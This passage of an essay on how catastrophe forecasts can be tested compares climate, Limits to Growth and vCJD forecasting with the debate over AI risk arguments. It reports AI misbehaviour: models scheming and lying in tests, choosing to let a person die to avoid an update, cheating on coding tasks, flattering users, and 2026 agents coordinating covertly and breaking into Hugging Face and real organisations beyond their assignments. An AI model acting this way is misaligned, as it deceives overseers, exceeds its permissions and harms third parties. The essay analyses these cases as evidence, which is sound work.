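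Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1981), in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, tested the claim that the oceans were hiding the warming against a different event. Mount Agung, a volcano in Indonesia, erupted in 1963 and left fine particles high in the atmosphere, which cooled the surface. Their model gave a cooling of more than 1.1°C without the oceans, 0.2°C with the ocean's surface layer included, and 0.1°C with deeper water as well. Observations suggested a cooling of about this size a year or two after the eruption. The same explanation could therefore be used to predict the cooling after an eruption, and the prediction was roughly right, though other fluctuations in the record prevented a firmer conclusion.

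Hansen and colleagues also combined several hundred weather stations into a global record. It showed that the cooling after 1940 was mainly in the north and that the world as a whole had warmed by about 0.4°C in a century. CO2 and volcanic particles together accounted for 75% of the variation in the smoothed global record. Adding one theory about changes in the sun's brightness raised this to 90%, but they gave the improvement little weight because they had chosen that theory after seeing the data, and other solar theories they tried made the fit worse.

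### Naming a decade

Hansen and colleagues then estimated when the warming should become distinguishable from natural variation. They used the standard deviation of global temperature over the past century, which was 0.1°C for ten-year intervals and 0.2°C for the full hundred years. They predicted that the warming would exceed one standard deviation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s, raising nominal confidence in the theory to about 85% and then 98%. These percentages are close to the chance that natural variation alone would stay below each level, so they don't account for how plausible the theory was beforehand.

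The predicted dates barely depended on the points that scientists disputed most. Estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 still ranged from 1.4°C to 5.6°C. But a more sensitive climate fitted the past century only if the oceans were also absorbing more heat, so high and low estimates led to similar predicted warming over the next two decades. Different assumptions about fossil fuel use also made little difference before 2000. Large volcanic eruptions could have been used to excuse a lack of warming, but Hansen and colleagues said that eruptions would delay the signal by no more than several years, barring an unusual coincidence.

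Critics could therefore test the forecast when the warming was due to reach two standard deviations. If global temperature had been no higher than usual at that point, the likelihood ratio would have been about 0.14 by the formula for bell-shaped noise used earlier, and the odds in favour of the theory should have dropped to about a seventh of their previous value. Its supporters could hardly have attributed the missing warming to the oceans, because the forecast already took them into account.

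Temperatures rose, and RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, later found that the 1981 projection had underestimated the observed trend by about 30%. That is a sizeable error, but sceptics had expected the projection to overestimate warming. It was still much more accurate than either a forecast of no change or a simple extension of earlier trends.

### Fingerprints

A rise in temperature doesn't show what caused it. A brighter sun would also warm the surface, so a sceptic could accept the warming and still doubt that people caused it. Researchers separate the two causes by the pattern of the change, a method called fingerprinting. *Celebrating the Anniversary of Three Key Events in Climate Change Science* (Santer, Bonfils and colleagues, 2019) traces the method's statistical basis to a 1979 paper by Klaus Hasselmann. Earlier studies had tested thousands of places one at a time,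 although neighbouring places tend to warm and cool together. Hasselmann proposed testing the whole global pattern at once.

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers run climate models with human influences included and extract the main pattern of temperature change across latitudes and heights. This is the fingerprint.
2. They calculate how strongly the fingerprint appears in the real measurements at each point in time, and fit a trend to the results.
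3. They do the same with long simulations in which nothing outside the climate system changes. Any trends in these results arise by chance.
4. They divide the real trend by the typical size of the chance trends.

For a record L years long, the result is

signal-to-noise ratio = real trend over L years / standard deviation of L-year chance trends

A ratio above 3 makes natural fluctuation an unlikely explanation.

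In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple model to predict that extra CO2 would warm the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. According to *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023), a brighter sun should warm the upper stratosphere instead. A thermometer on the ground would give similar readings under either explanation, but an instrument 40 km up would show cooling if extra CO2 were the cause and warming if a brighter sun were. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two explanations sooner by measuring the upper stratosphere than by measuring only at the surface.

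The stratosphere also responds without most of the delay that worried Charney's group. In a simulation by Hansen and colleagues, an instant doubling of CO2 cooled the stratosphere by about 5°C within a few months, before the oceans or the troposphere had responded.

Satellite records show the predicted pattern. Between 1986 and 2022, the layer centred about 45 km up cooled by roughly 2.2°C, while the lower troposphere warmed by about 0.8°C or less, depending on the dataset and layer. Including the higher layer made the pattern much easier to detect.

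| Layers included | Signal-to-noise ratio, 1986–2022 |
|---|---|
| Troposphere only | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| Troposphere and lower stratosphere | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| Troposphere and whole stratosphere | 37.3 to 38.7 |

The models overestimated the cooling of the stratosphere, for reasons that remain unclear. But the fingerprint would disappear only if they underestimated the stratosphere's natural variability more than tenfold, and Santer and colleagues found no sign of an error that large. A model can evidently be wrong about the size of an effect and still identify its cause. In the lower stratosphere, much of the cooling came from human damage to the ozone layer rather than from CO2. The upper layers are better evidence about CO2 partly because ozone affects them less.

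Detection took longer with data from the troposphere alone. Santer and colleagues found in 2019 that all three satellite records had passed a ratio of 3 by 2002. Two had passed 5, particle physicists' standard for a discovery, by 2005, and all three had by 2016. Satellite measurements began in late 1978, so even a well-understood process took more than twenty years to show up clearly in the layer where people live.

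### How early the evidence was there

Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, asked when scientists could have detected human influence on the climate if they had used modern instruments and models from 1860. Using simulations from nine models, they put the date at about 1885. Good measurements of the stratosphere over the Northern Hemisphere's middle latitudes alone would have been enough to detect it by 1894. The researchers note in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* that CO2 rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024. In the troposphere, the signal emerged only in the second half of the 20th century.

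The result comes from simulations, so it isn't further evidence that the models are right, but it shows how much the choice of instrument would have mattered if they are. Conditions at ground level looked ordinary for the first century of human influence, and someone who concluded that no evidence existed would have been wrong. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* applies the same reasoning to ozone. Scientists first reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but with accurate measurements from 1950 onwards, they could probably have identified human-caused losses high above the tropics as early as 1957.

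Even with satellite measurements, a Victorian scientist would have had little reason to treat a slight cooling of the stratosphere as a sign of warming below it, because nobody predicted that pattern until 1967.

### Limits to growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used a computer model called World3 to study how population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect each other. It concluded that food production, industrial output and eventually population would decline during the 21st century if the world kept pursuing economic growth. It presented the curves from many runs of the model, with different assumptions, as general tendencies rather than exact predictions.

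In one run, the model holds world population constant after 1975. Industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially for decades, until nonrenewable resources run out and industry suddenly collapses. Years of improvement would therefore match this run's prediction, even though it ends in collapse.

Scenarios like these stay close together because a limit has little effect until growth approaches it. Suppose a country has enough of some mineral to last s years at its present rate of use, but its use grows at a rate r each year. The mineral will last

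ln(1 + r × s) / r years

In a hypothetical case, two countries use equal amounts of a mineral, and use grows by 4% a year in both. The first country's stock would last 250 years at today's rate, but with this growth it runs out in about 60. The second country's stock is twice as large and runs out in about 76. If scarcity doesn't affect use beforehand, the two countries' figures for mineral use are identical for 60 years, so no analysis of those figures could show which country has the larger stock. Geologists could tell much earlier by measuring what was left in the ground. After 40 years, the first country would have used about 40% of its mineral and the second about 20%.

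In *Update to limits to growth*, Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four World3 scenarios with observed global data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade of her study. In one, pollution then causes a collapse; in the other, which assumes rapid advances in technology, the decline is gentler. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but Herrington reports that the differences between the scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

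So the data did not favour collapse over the gentler decline. A slightly closer fit is only weak evidence for a scenario. Suppose one scenario misses an observed figure by 5% and another misses it by 6%, when even the correct scenario would typically be off by 10%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, the same as for a year with a lobbying scandal in the earlier example. Herrington used several measures, but the extra ones add only a little evidence because population, industry and pollution grow together.

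The fit is evidence that the world hasn't followed the path with the smallest declines, which assumed that people would deliberately limit growth. It also suggests that World3 represents growth reasonably well. But the prediction of collapse depends on other parts of the model, such as what happens to industry as resources become expensive or pollution accumulates, and fifty years of growth have tested those parts only lightly. A forecast of another century of growth could also have fitted the same fifty years, and comparing World3's scenarios with each other can't rule that forecast out.

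The best-fitting scenario has also changed. In earlier comparisons, Graham Turner found the closest match with a different scenario, in which a resource shortage causes the collapse. Collapse has different causes in the resource and pollution scenarios, so the data that favoured the second counted against the first. A defender could still say that collapse has been among the best-fitting outcomes every time.

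In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the model's settings to fit the data more closely. The new version still collapses in the coming decade, though most of the curves peak higher and a few years later. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on the exact settings used earlier. But the new version doesn't independently confirm the collapse, because it keeps the same equations, and data from a period of growth can't test how well they describe decline. One delay of a few years is a reasonable correction, but a new delay with every refit would keep postponing the date by which the forecast could be proved wrong.

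The forecast is becoming easier to test. Both Herrington's best-fitting scenarios and the recalibrated model show growth ending within about the next decade. If industrial output and food per person were still rising steadily in the 2040s, that would be strong evidence against all of them. That test would come about seventy years after the original forecast, partly because the forecast allowed most of a century for the decline to begin.

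### How quiet years lowered the vCJD forecasts

In March 1996, the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The likely cause of this variant CJD (vCJD) was beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Millions of people had eaten British beef during the cattle epidemic of the 1980s. Nobody knew how many had been infected or how long the disease took to cause symptoms.

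These two unknowns made the early deaths very hard to interpret. A dozen deaths could mean that a few dozen people were infected and many had already fallen ill, or just as easily that tens of thousands were infected and almost all of them were still well. The second possibility was plausible because kuru, a related disease that spread through funeral feasts in Papua New Guinea, sometimes took more than 50 years to appear.

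Simon Cousens and colleagues (1997), in *Predicting the CJD epidemic in humans*, estimated that there could eventually be between 75 and 80,000 cases of vCJD. Azra Ghani and colleagues (2000), in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain*, estimated between 63 and 136,000 cases among people with the genetic type found in all the patients tested by then, about 40% of the population. The upper limit had risen even though case numbers had stayed modest for three more years. The two groups had made different assumptions, including about how long the incubation period might be, and a longer incubation period means that more infections could still be hidden.

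Under fixed assumptions, though, quiet years do lower the upper limit. The basic calculation divides the deaths so far by the proportion of eventual deaths that should already have happened:

estimated total = deaths so far / proportion of incubation periods already over

The table applies this to the British death figures published by the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit in Edinburgh. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone caught the disease in the middle of 1989 and that nobody died of anything else first. One column assumes that half of the infected people fall ill within 12 years, and the other assumes 40 years. The relative spread is the same in both, so in the 40-year column about two thirds fall ill between 24 and 66 years after infection.

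| End of year | Deaths so far | Total if half fall ill within 12 years | Total if half fall ill within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13 | 75 | 32,000 |
| 2000 | 84 | 180 | 13,000 |
| 2004 | 148 | 213 | 5,100 |
| 2010 | 171 | 195 | 1,600 |
| 2016 | 178 | 187 | 780 |

The two assumptions give totals that differ by a factor of more than 400 at the end of 1996, but only about four by 2016. The estimated total in the right-hand column kept falling because the deaths expected from a large hidden epidemic never came. This made the long incubation period hard to believe, since the total should have stayed about the same from one date to the next if that period were correct, as it roughly does in the 12-year column after 2000. Someone could have kept the total at 32,000 only by repeatedly lengthening the assumed incubation period.

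Epidemiologists used more realistic versions of this method, which spread infections over the years of the cattle epidemic and accounted for patients' ages. In 2001, Jérôme Huillard d'Aignaux and colleagues found in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* that the data still allowed for several million infections. But infections on that scale would fit the small number of cases only if the typical incubation period was longer than a human life, so most infected people would die of something else. The team therefore expected several thousand cases at most. The number of deaths could become fairly predictable even while the number of hidden infections remained almost unknown.

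Annual vCJD deaths in the UK peaked at 28 in 2000 and had dropped to 17 by 2002. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani et al., 2003) then projected about 40 more deaths, with a range of 9 to 540. The range widened to 10 to 2,600 when the projection included a survey that had tested stored appendixes for signs of the infection. By the end of 2016 there had been 57 more deaths, for a total of 178.

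That total lies within the 1997 range, but this hardly makes the forecast a success, since the top of the range was about a thousand times the bottom. The range was useful because it reflected the uncertainty at the time and because later data could correct its upper end. Governments had to take the possibility of 80,000 deaths seriously in 1997, but anyone who still expected that many by 2003 would have needed to explain why annual deaths were falling.

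Some doubt remains because a later survey found signs of the infection in 16 of 32,441 appendixes, or about one in 2,000, which would imply tens of thousands of carriers in Britain. The patient who died in 2016 also had a different genetic type from the earlier patients who had been tested, so people of that type might take longer to fall ill. The hidden version of the forecast has therefore narrowed to a prediction of further cases among people of that type, which doctors can look for.

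### A date, a pattern and a bound

All three forecasts began with evidence that could barely distinguish them from their rivals. The climate forecast became testable because Hansen and colleagues named the decades in which warming should emerge, and Manabe and Wetherald had described a pattern that a brighter sun would not produce. The vCJD forecasts gave no date or pattern, but their upper bound would have to fall if deaths remained rare. *The Limits to Growth* gave a time frame of about a century, and its scenarios were nearly the same in the early decades, so its supporters and critics could both interpret fifty years of data as they liked.

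The forecasters needed to know something about the process between the cause and the harm, such as how quickly oceans absorb heat or how incubation periods vary from person to person. They could then work out how long a quiet period could last before it became evidence against their forecasts, even without knowing how severe the harm would be. In 1981, estimates of the eventual warming still differed by a factor of four, and the first vCJD estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

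Gradual-failure scenarios have no model as well established as those in climate science. Charney's group knew the direct heating effect of doubled CO2 to within about 25%, from calculations that others had checked against laboratory measurements. Nobody has a similar figure for how much political influence people lose when AI systems take over a given share of the work. Kulveit and colleagues' model of wages is a simplified illustration. Fingerprint studies also depend on simulations of thousands of years of climate without human interference, which show how much the climate varies by chance. There is no trustworthy simulation of modern society without AI, and there is only one actual history to study.

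Measurements are also less reliable in the AI case, because Christiano's automated economy could distort the records that people use to judge it, and those records might become less accurate as AI spread. Satellite temperature records contained errors from drifting orbits and ageing instruments, and research groups argued for years over how to correct them. But the atmosphere does not respond to being measured, so the groups could compare their corrections and gradually reduce the errors. Likewise, a growing number of vCJD infections could not have made doctors record fewer deaths.

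## The dispute over whether AI catastrophe arguments can be tested

Critics have complained for years that nobody can test warnings of AI catastrophe. Most of these critics had sudden catastrophe in mind, so only part of their complaint applies to gradual failure.

### From Andreessen to Mechanize

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, arguing that AI would save the world. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, called it a manifesto. Andreessen dismissed as unscientific the fear that AI will kill everyone and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how people would know when they were entering a danger zone.

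These are fair questions, and the one about the danger zone is especially hard for gradual-failure scenarios, since Kasirzadeh left locating dangerous thresholds to other work. But Andreessen's own forecast has a similar weakness. He wrote that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will", because falling prices create new demand and so new work. If AI took the new jobs too, he expected the cycle to repeat. He named no period after which continued unemployment would show he was wrong, so a supporter could treat any wave of job losses as the beginning of the next boom.

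Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, complained more precisely in an online comment that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. Moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 16. Barnett argued that people whose model of the world justifies such confidence should be able to use it to predict something that would happen sooner.

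*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The three critics run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, as Andreessen does through his investments. That interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

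Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that a powerful enough system with such preferences would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues want a theory of training that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

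Their best-known example concerns friendly chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a system's motives, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same is true of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be a kind gesture or part of a plot to poison everyone, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

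The cookies have a likelihood ratio near 1, because kind colleagues and poisoners would both bring them. They therefore leave poisoning about as improbable as it was before, when the estimate rested on people having known many colleagues, very few of whom were murderers. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems more capable than humans. The example shows that friendly behaviour can't justify suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the suspicion was reasonable to begin with.

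That depends on how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could shape the brain only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI system directly and so gives developers much finer control. A commenter on a copy of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers can't yet use most of that control because they don't understand the connections well enough, so in practice they choose a fairly simple measure of success and see what works.

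Two claims in the essay are also in tension. Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory makes no predictions about present systems, but they write that it would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people "rarely, if ever" catch them doing. The good behaviour of present systems can count against the theory only if the theory makes predictions about them, in which case it is testable and has done badly so far.

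The complaints are consistent if Yudkowsky and Soares made predictions and withdrew them when they failed. Barnett and colleagues accuse them of something like this. They write that the pair didn't foresee how easily developers would make language models behave in a friendly way, and later maintained that their theory had always been compatible with this. As with other retreats to a hidden version, whether this is a fault depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted and how much they lowered their confidence afterwards.

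### Can a claim be sound if nobody can check it?

Defenders of the catastrophe arguments often reply, correctly, that a claim can be hard to check without being false. If no available observation bears on whether AI will kill everyone, the claim that it won't is equally untestable, and the lack of a test can't be evidence against both. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that the real reason for suspicion is high confidence in a claim that nobody can check in practice. This applies equally to someone who is almost certain that AI is safe.

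Another commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that the case for AI risk has to be partly logical. If someone can think of a way for an AI system to deceive its trainers that current systems are too weak to carry out, that is already a reason to worry about stronger ones. Such reasoning can justify some concern, but confidence drops quickly with each added step. A review in Lawfare, a law and security publication, called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who was 80% sure of the pessimistic answer to each question, and treated the three as independent, should be only 51% sure of all three.

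Yudkowsky also answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. The usual example is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. A human playing it can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. Similarly, nobody can tell when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour.

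The principle is sound, but people know the atom's half-life because they have measured many atoms like it, and they know Stockfish's strength from many games. Barnett replied that he had seen no comparable reason to expect AI to lead to one particular end state, let alone one in which everyone dies. Another participant pointed out that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also predict where the asteroid will be before then, even without knowing its colour. Ignorance of the details explains why a theory makes few predictions, but people should have less confidence in a theory that makes none. In a LessWrong discussion, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* rejected the charge of unfalsifiability but conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

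Some defenders say that they did make predictions and that their critics have changed. One compared the dispute to an argument about whether a fire will kill a dog. Warning that it will is a testable prediction against someone who expects the fire to go out, but not against someone who expects the fire to grow and somehow spare the dog. Similarly, people who warned about AI could test their view against that of critics who thought human-level AI was impossible in our lifetimes. There is much less to test when critics expect equally capable AI but a good outcome.

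This is a good reply to the claim that the pessimists never predicted anything. It doesn't help resolve the remaining disagreement, because making better predictions than people who expected little from AI isn't evidence that capable AI will be deadly. A prediction also deserves little credit if everyone in the field already expected it. Another commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay made this point about "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers described an example in 1998, before MIRI existed. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

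### Yudkowsky and Soares's own answer

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the evidence about friendly chatbots in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website. They accept that modern AI systems are helpful to most users most of the time. A system that truly wants to help would behave this way, but so would one with odd drives that merely coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. They conclude that people should look at unusual cases, and they list six kinds:

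- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, schemed and lied in tests.
- In an invented scenario, nine of ten models chose to let a person die, or acted out that choice, to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, praised Nazism.
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

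They treat a system's own assurances as weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it gave those assurances. In the cookie example, this would be like an office that had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* also warns that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. Some Claude models have resisted attempts to make them harmful, but *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* argues that a system that valued only a crude substitute for harmlessness would often resist too.

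This is a better answer than the complaint about untestability suggests, because it names a rival theory (that it is easy to make AI systems nice) and observations that should favour one theory over the other. But Barnett and colleagues call the same six kinds of behaviour human rather than alien, pointing out, for example, that Hitler was a real person. Both sides accept that the behaviour occurred but disagree about what an alien mind would do, which is difficult to settle because nobody listed the distinguishing signs beforehand. A forum commenter thought the distinction did not matter, because a human with vastly more power than everyone else would be dangerous too.

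If Yudkowsky and Soares count the six cases of misbehaviour as evidence that AI systems have alien drives, they must also accept that a record without such misbehaviour would have been evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misbehaviour had a probability of 0.9 if AI systems have alien drives and 0.6 if they are easy to make nice. Seeing it should then multiply the odds of alien drives by 1.5, and not seeing it should have cut them to a quarter. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they call language models noisy evidence, not worthless evidence. One LessWrong commenter was fairly sure that a clean record wouldn't have changed their minds. If the commenter is right, the six cases shouldn't have made them more confident either.

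Others reject nearly all evidence from current systems. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that dangerous systems would be able to plot quietly and then act precisely on their plans, and that language models have turned out harmless because they lack this ability. This position is consistent, but it makes the misbehaviour of language models as uninformative as their good behaviour. Another LessWrong commenter imagined a system that would consider rebelling only once it was certain that nobody was testing it and it would win. This is the excuse Keeley described for conspirators, and it could explain good behaviour in almost any test.

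*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* is a line-by-line reply to the three critics. In it, a commenter called S.K. defends the book's parables. S.K. considers Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate habit that makes people take his arguments less seriously, but thinks the arguments are just as relevant. This is fair, though readers can rarely learn from a parable what to measure.

### The agent incidents of 2026

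Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

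That month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The essay's claim is still literally true, because none of these agents is known to have been plotting to kill anyone. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack matters more for the essay's separate argument that OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing problems. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on the unauthorised attack, which suggests that this progress has not been steady.

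A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The newer model was less obedient on this measure, but these figures don't show how often the public version would do the same.

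The incidents are much weaker evidence for the theory of alien drives. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test is scored is behaving much as we would expect from reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had named among the most plausible AI risks. Both theories allow for such an attack, so it is mainly evidence against the view that AI systems are easy to keep obedient. It is also unclear whether the agents would have sought lasting power or stopped once they understood the scoring. In Anthropic's case, the models could reach real organisations because of the company's own mistakes, and they may not have known that the organisations were real.

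Anyone who explained away the earlier good behaviour should be careful about claiming the incidents as confirmation. If a dangerous system would wait until it was sure to succeed, it would not launch a clumsy attack that investigators could reconstruct from thousands of messages. The attack is better evidence for a theory, such as Christiano's, that also predicts visible misbehaviour by weaker systems.

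The agents' messages also support Boudry's view that large plots leave traces, though investigators read the messages only after the damage was done. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

### What carries over to gradual failure

Gradual-failure scenarios can more easily meet the demand for predictions about earlier systems. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the decisive evidence comes after AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano describes causes that he thinks are already at work, as do Kulveit and colleagues. If automation spread for twenty years while police figures continued to match household surveys and labour's share of income held steady, both gradual accounts would lose support. The same evidence could leave the theory of sudden catastrophe almost unaffected.

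Gradual failure scenarios are harder to refute in another respect, because the symptoms they predict are so ordinary. A theory that predicted open plotting by present AI systems would have lost most of its support during the years of friendly chatbots, whereas one that predicts more lobbying and slightly worse statistics loses very little support in a normal year.

Friendly behaviour by AI systems is poor evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' account, because that account doesn't require the systems to be hostile. The co-worker in the cookie example could be entirely kind, and the trouble would come from everyone else forgetting how to bake. Christiano's influence-seeking systems, by contrast, would have to hide their aims as the poisoner does, so the demand for specific evidence applies fully to them.

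In response to arguments about sudden catastrophe, Barnett and colleagues say they expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They suggest Microsoft is already in that position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They argue that people could notice and correct problems during this stage. Gradual-failure scenarios include the same stage, but in them competition may keep people from fixing a problem they can see clearly.

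The evidence that newer chatbots follow instructions better doesn't settle that disagreement, because a system that obeys its owner perfectly can still manipulate customers to raise profits. To test the gradual account, people would need to know whether companies and governments correct such harms when doing so is expensive.

Barnett and colleagues also object to theories that explain events only afterwards and to arguments that rest on analogies. These objections apply less well to the gradual scenarios, because Christiano made his account easier to refute when critics pressed him, and its comparisons with lobbying concern real institutions that people can study. The accounts are still vague, though, and Jedlička's complaint that they leave out social processes suggests that they need more detail before their predictions can be precise.

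The objection to unsupported confidence applies most strongly to someone who is nearly certain of gradual failure, gives no date and can't name any measurement that would change their mind. It applies less to someone who gives gradual failure a 10% probability and leaves it near 10% through years of ambiguous news, because that person isn't claiming to know much. Critch's 50% is a bolder claim, but he attached dates to it, so later events can show that he was overconfident.

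### How little the forecasters expected to learn

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, measured how much near-term evidence would help resolve the disagreement. Its 22 participants included a concerned group of experts in relevant fields and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

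The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because neither group could expect its own forecast to move in a particular direction. Each could expect the other's to move because they disagreed about what the test would find. If every such question independently closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the gap would take 14 questions. Because the typical sceptic starts at 0.12%, even a result with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise that forecast only to about 2.3%.

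The difficulty of testing AI risk is more than a debating point, because people who were looking for evidence to settle their disagreement expected to find very little of it within seven years. The study included only 22 people and can't show that no better question exists. The 2026 incidents are relevant to the question about copying and shutdown but don't answer it, because breaking into other computers is only part of what such a system would need to do.

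The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many gradual failures would count under this definition, including some too slow or too mild to count as an existential catastrophe by 2100. Much of the dispute may therefore be about speed and severity. But nobody alive can check a forecast for the next thousand years.

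The institute has since surveyed experts and superforecasters about the pace of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These surveys involved different people from the earlier dispute and asked about arrival, not catastrophe. Still, the three-year difference suggests that the earlier disagreement was less about when capable AI will arrive than about what it will do afterwards.

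Another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin, judging by recent test results. Forecasts of AI capabilities can thus be proved wrong within a year or two, while forecasts of catastrophe remain almost untested. If progress keeps exceeding expectations, people will have less time to gather the evidence needed to assess gradual-failure scenarios, and that evidence accumulates slowly.

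## How to get evidence before the late stages

People who only watch the news will learn little about gradual failure for years, but there are quicker ways to get evidence. Researchers can test the causes that the scenarios rely on, or look for a combination of changes that would be unlikely if the benign explanation were true. Believers and sceptics can agree in advance on what would change their minds. Institutions can also try to take back decisions they have handed to AI systems and see whether they succeed.

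### Testing the causes

The owner of the old house can get evidence about the foundation without looking at the cracks. If a soil sample shows solid rock underneath, the foundation is very unlikely to be sinking. If it shows soft clay, the fear becomes more reasonable, although most houses on clay stay up.

Gradual-failure scenarios also depend on premises that people can test now. Suppose a scenario requires a premise that has a 50% chance of being true under the benign rival. Disproving the premise would rule out the scenario, but confirming it would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, which would raise a 10% belief in the scenario to about 18%. Testing premises is therefore better for refuting a scenario than for establishing it. Even so, these tests rarely refute a scenario outright, because a defender can often replace the premise with a weaker one.

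Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) disputes the premise that people will lose more to their AI agents as the agents become more capable, arguing that economics gives no support for it. An agent can earn extra income, called agency rents, because the person who hired it can't see everything it knows and does. That person may also get less of what they wanted, which economists call agency failure. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an employer loses 10 of the 100 units of value an agent creates, it might lose 20 when an agent creates 200, and would keep 180 instead of 90.

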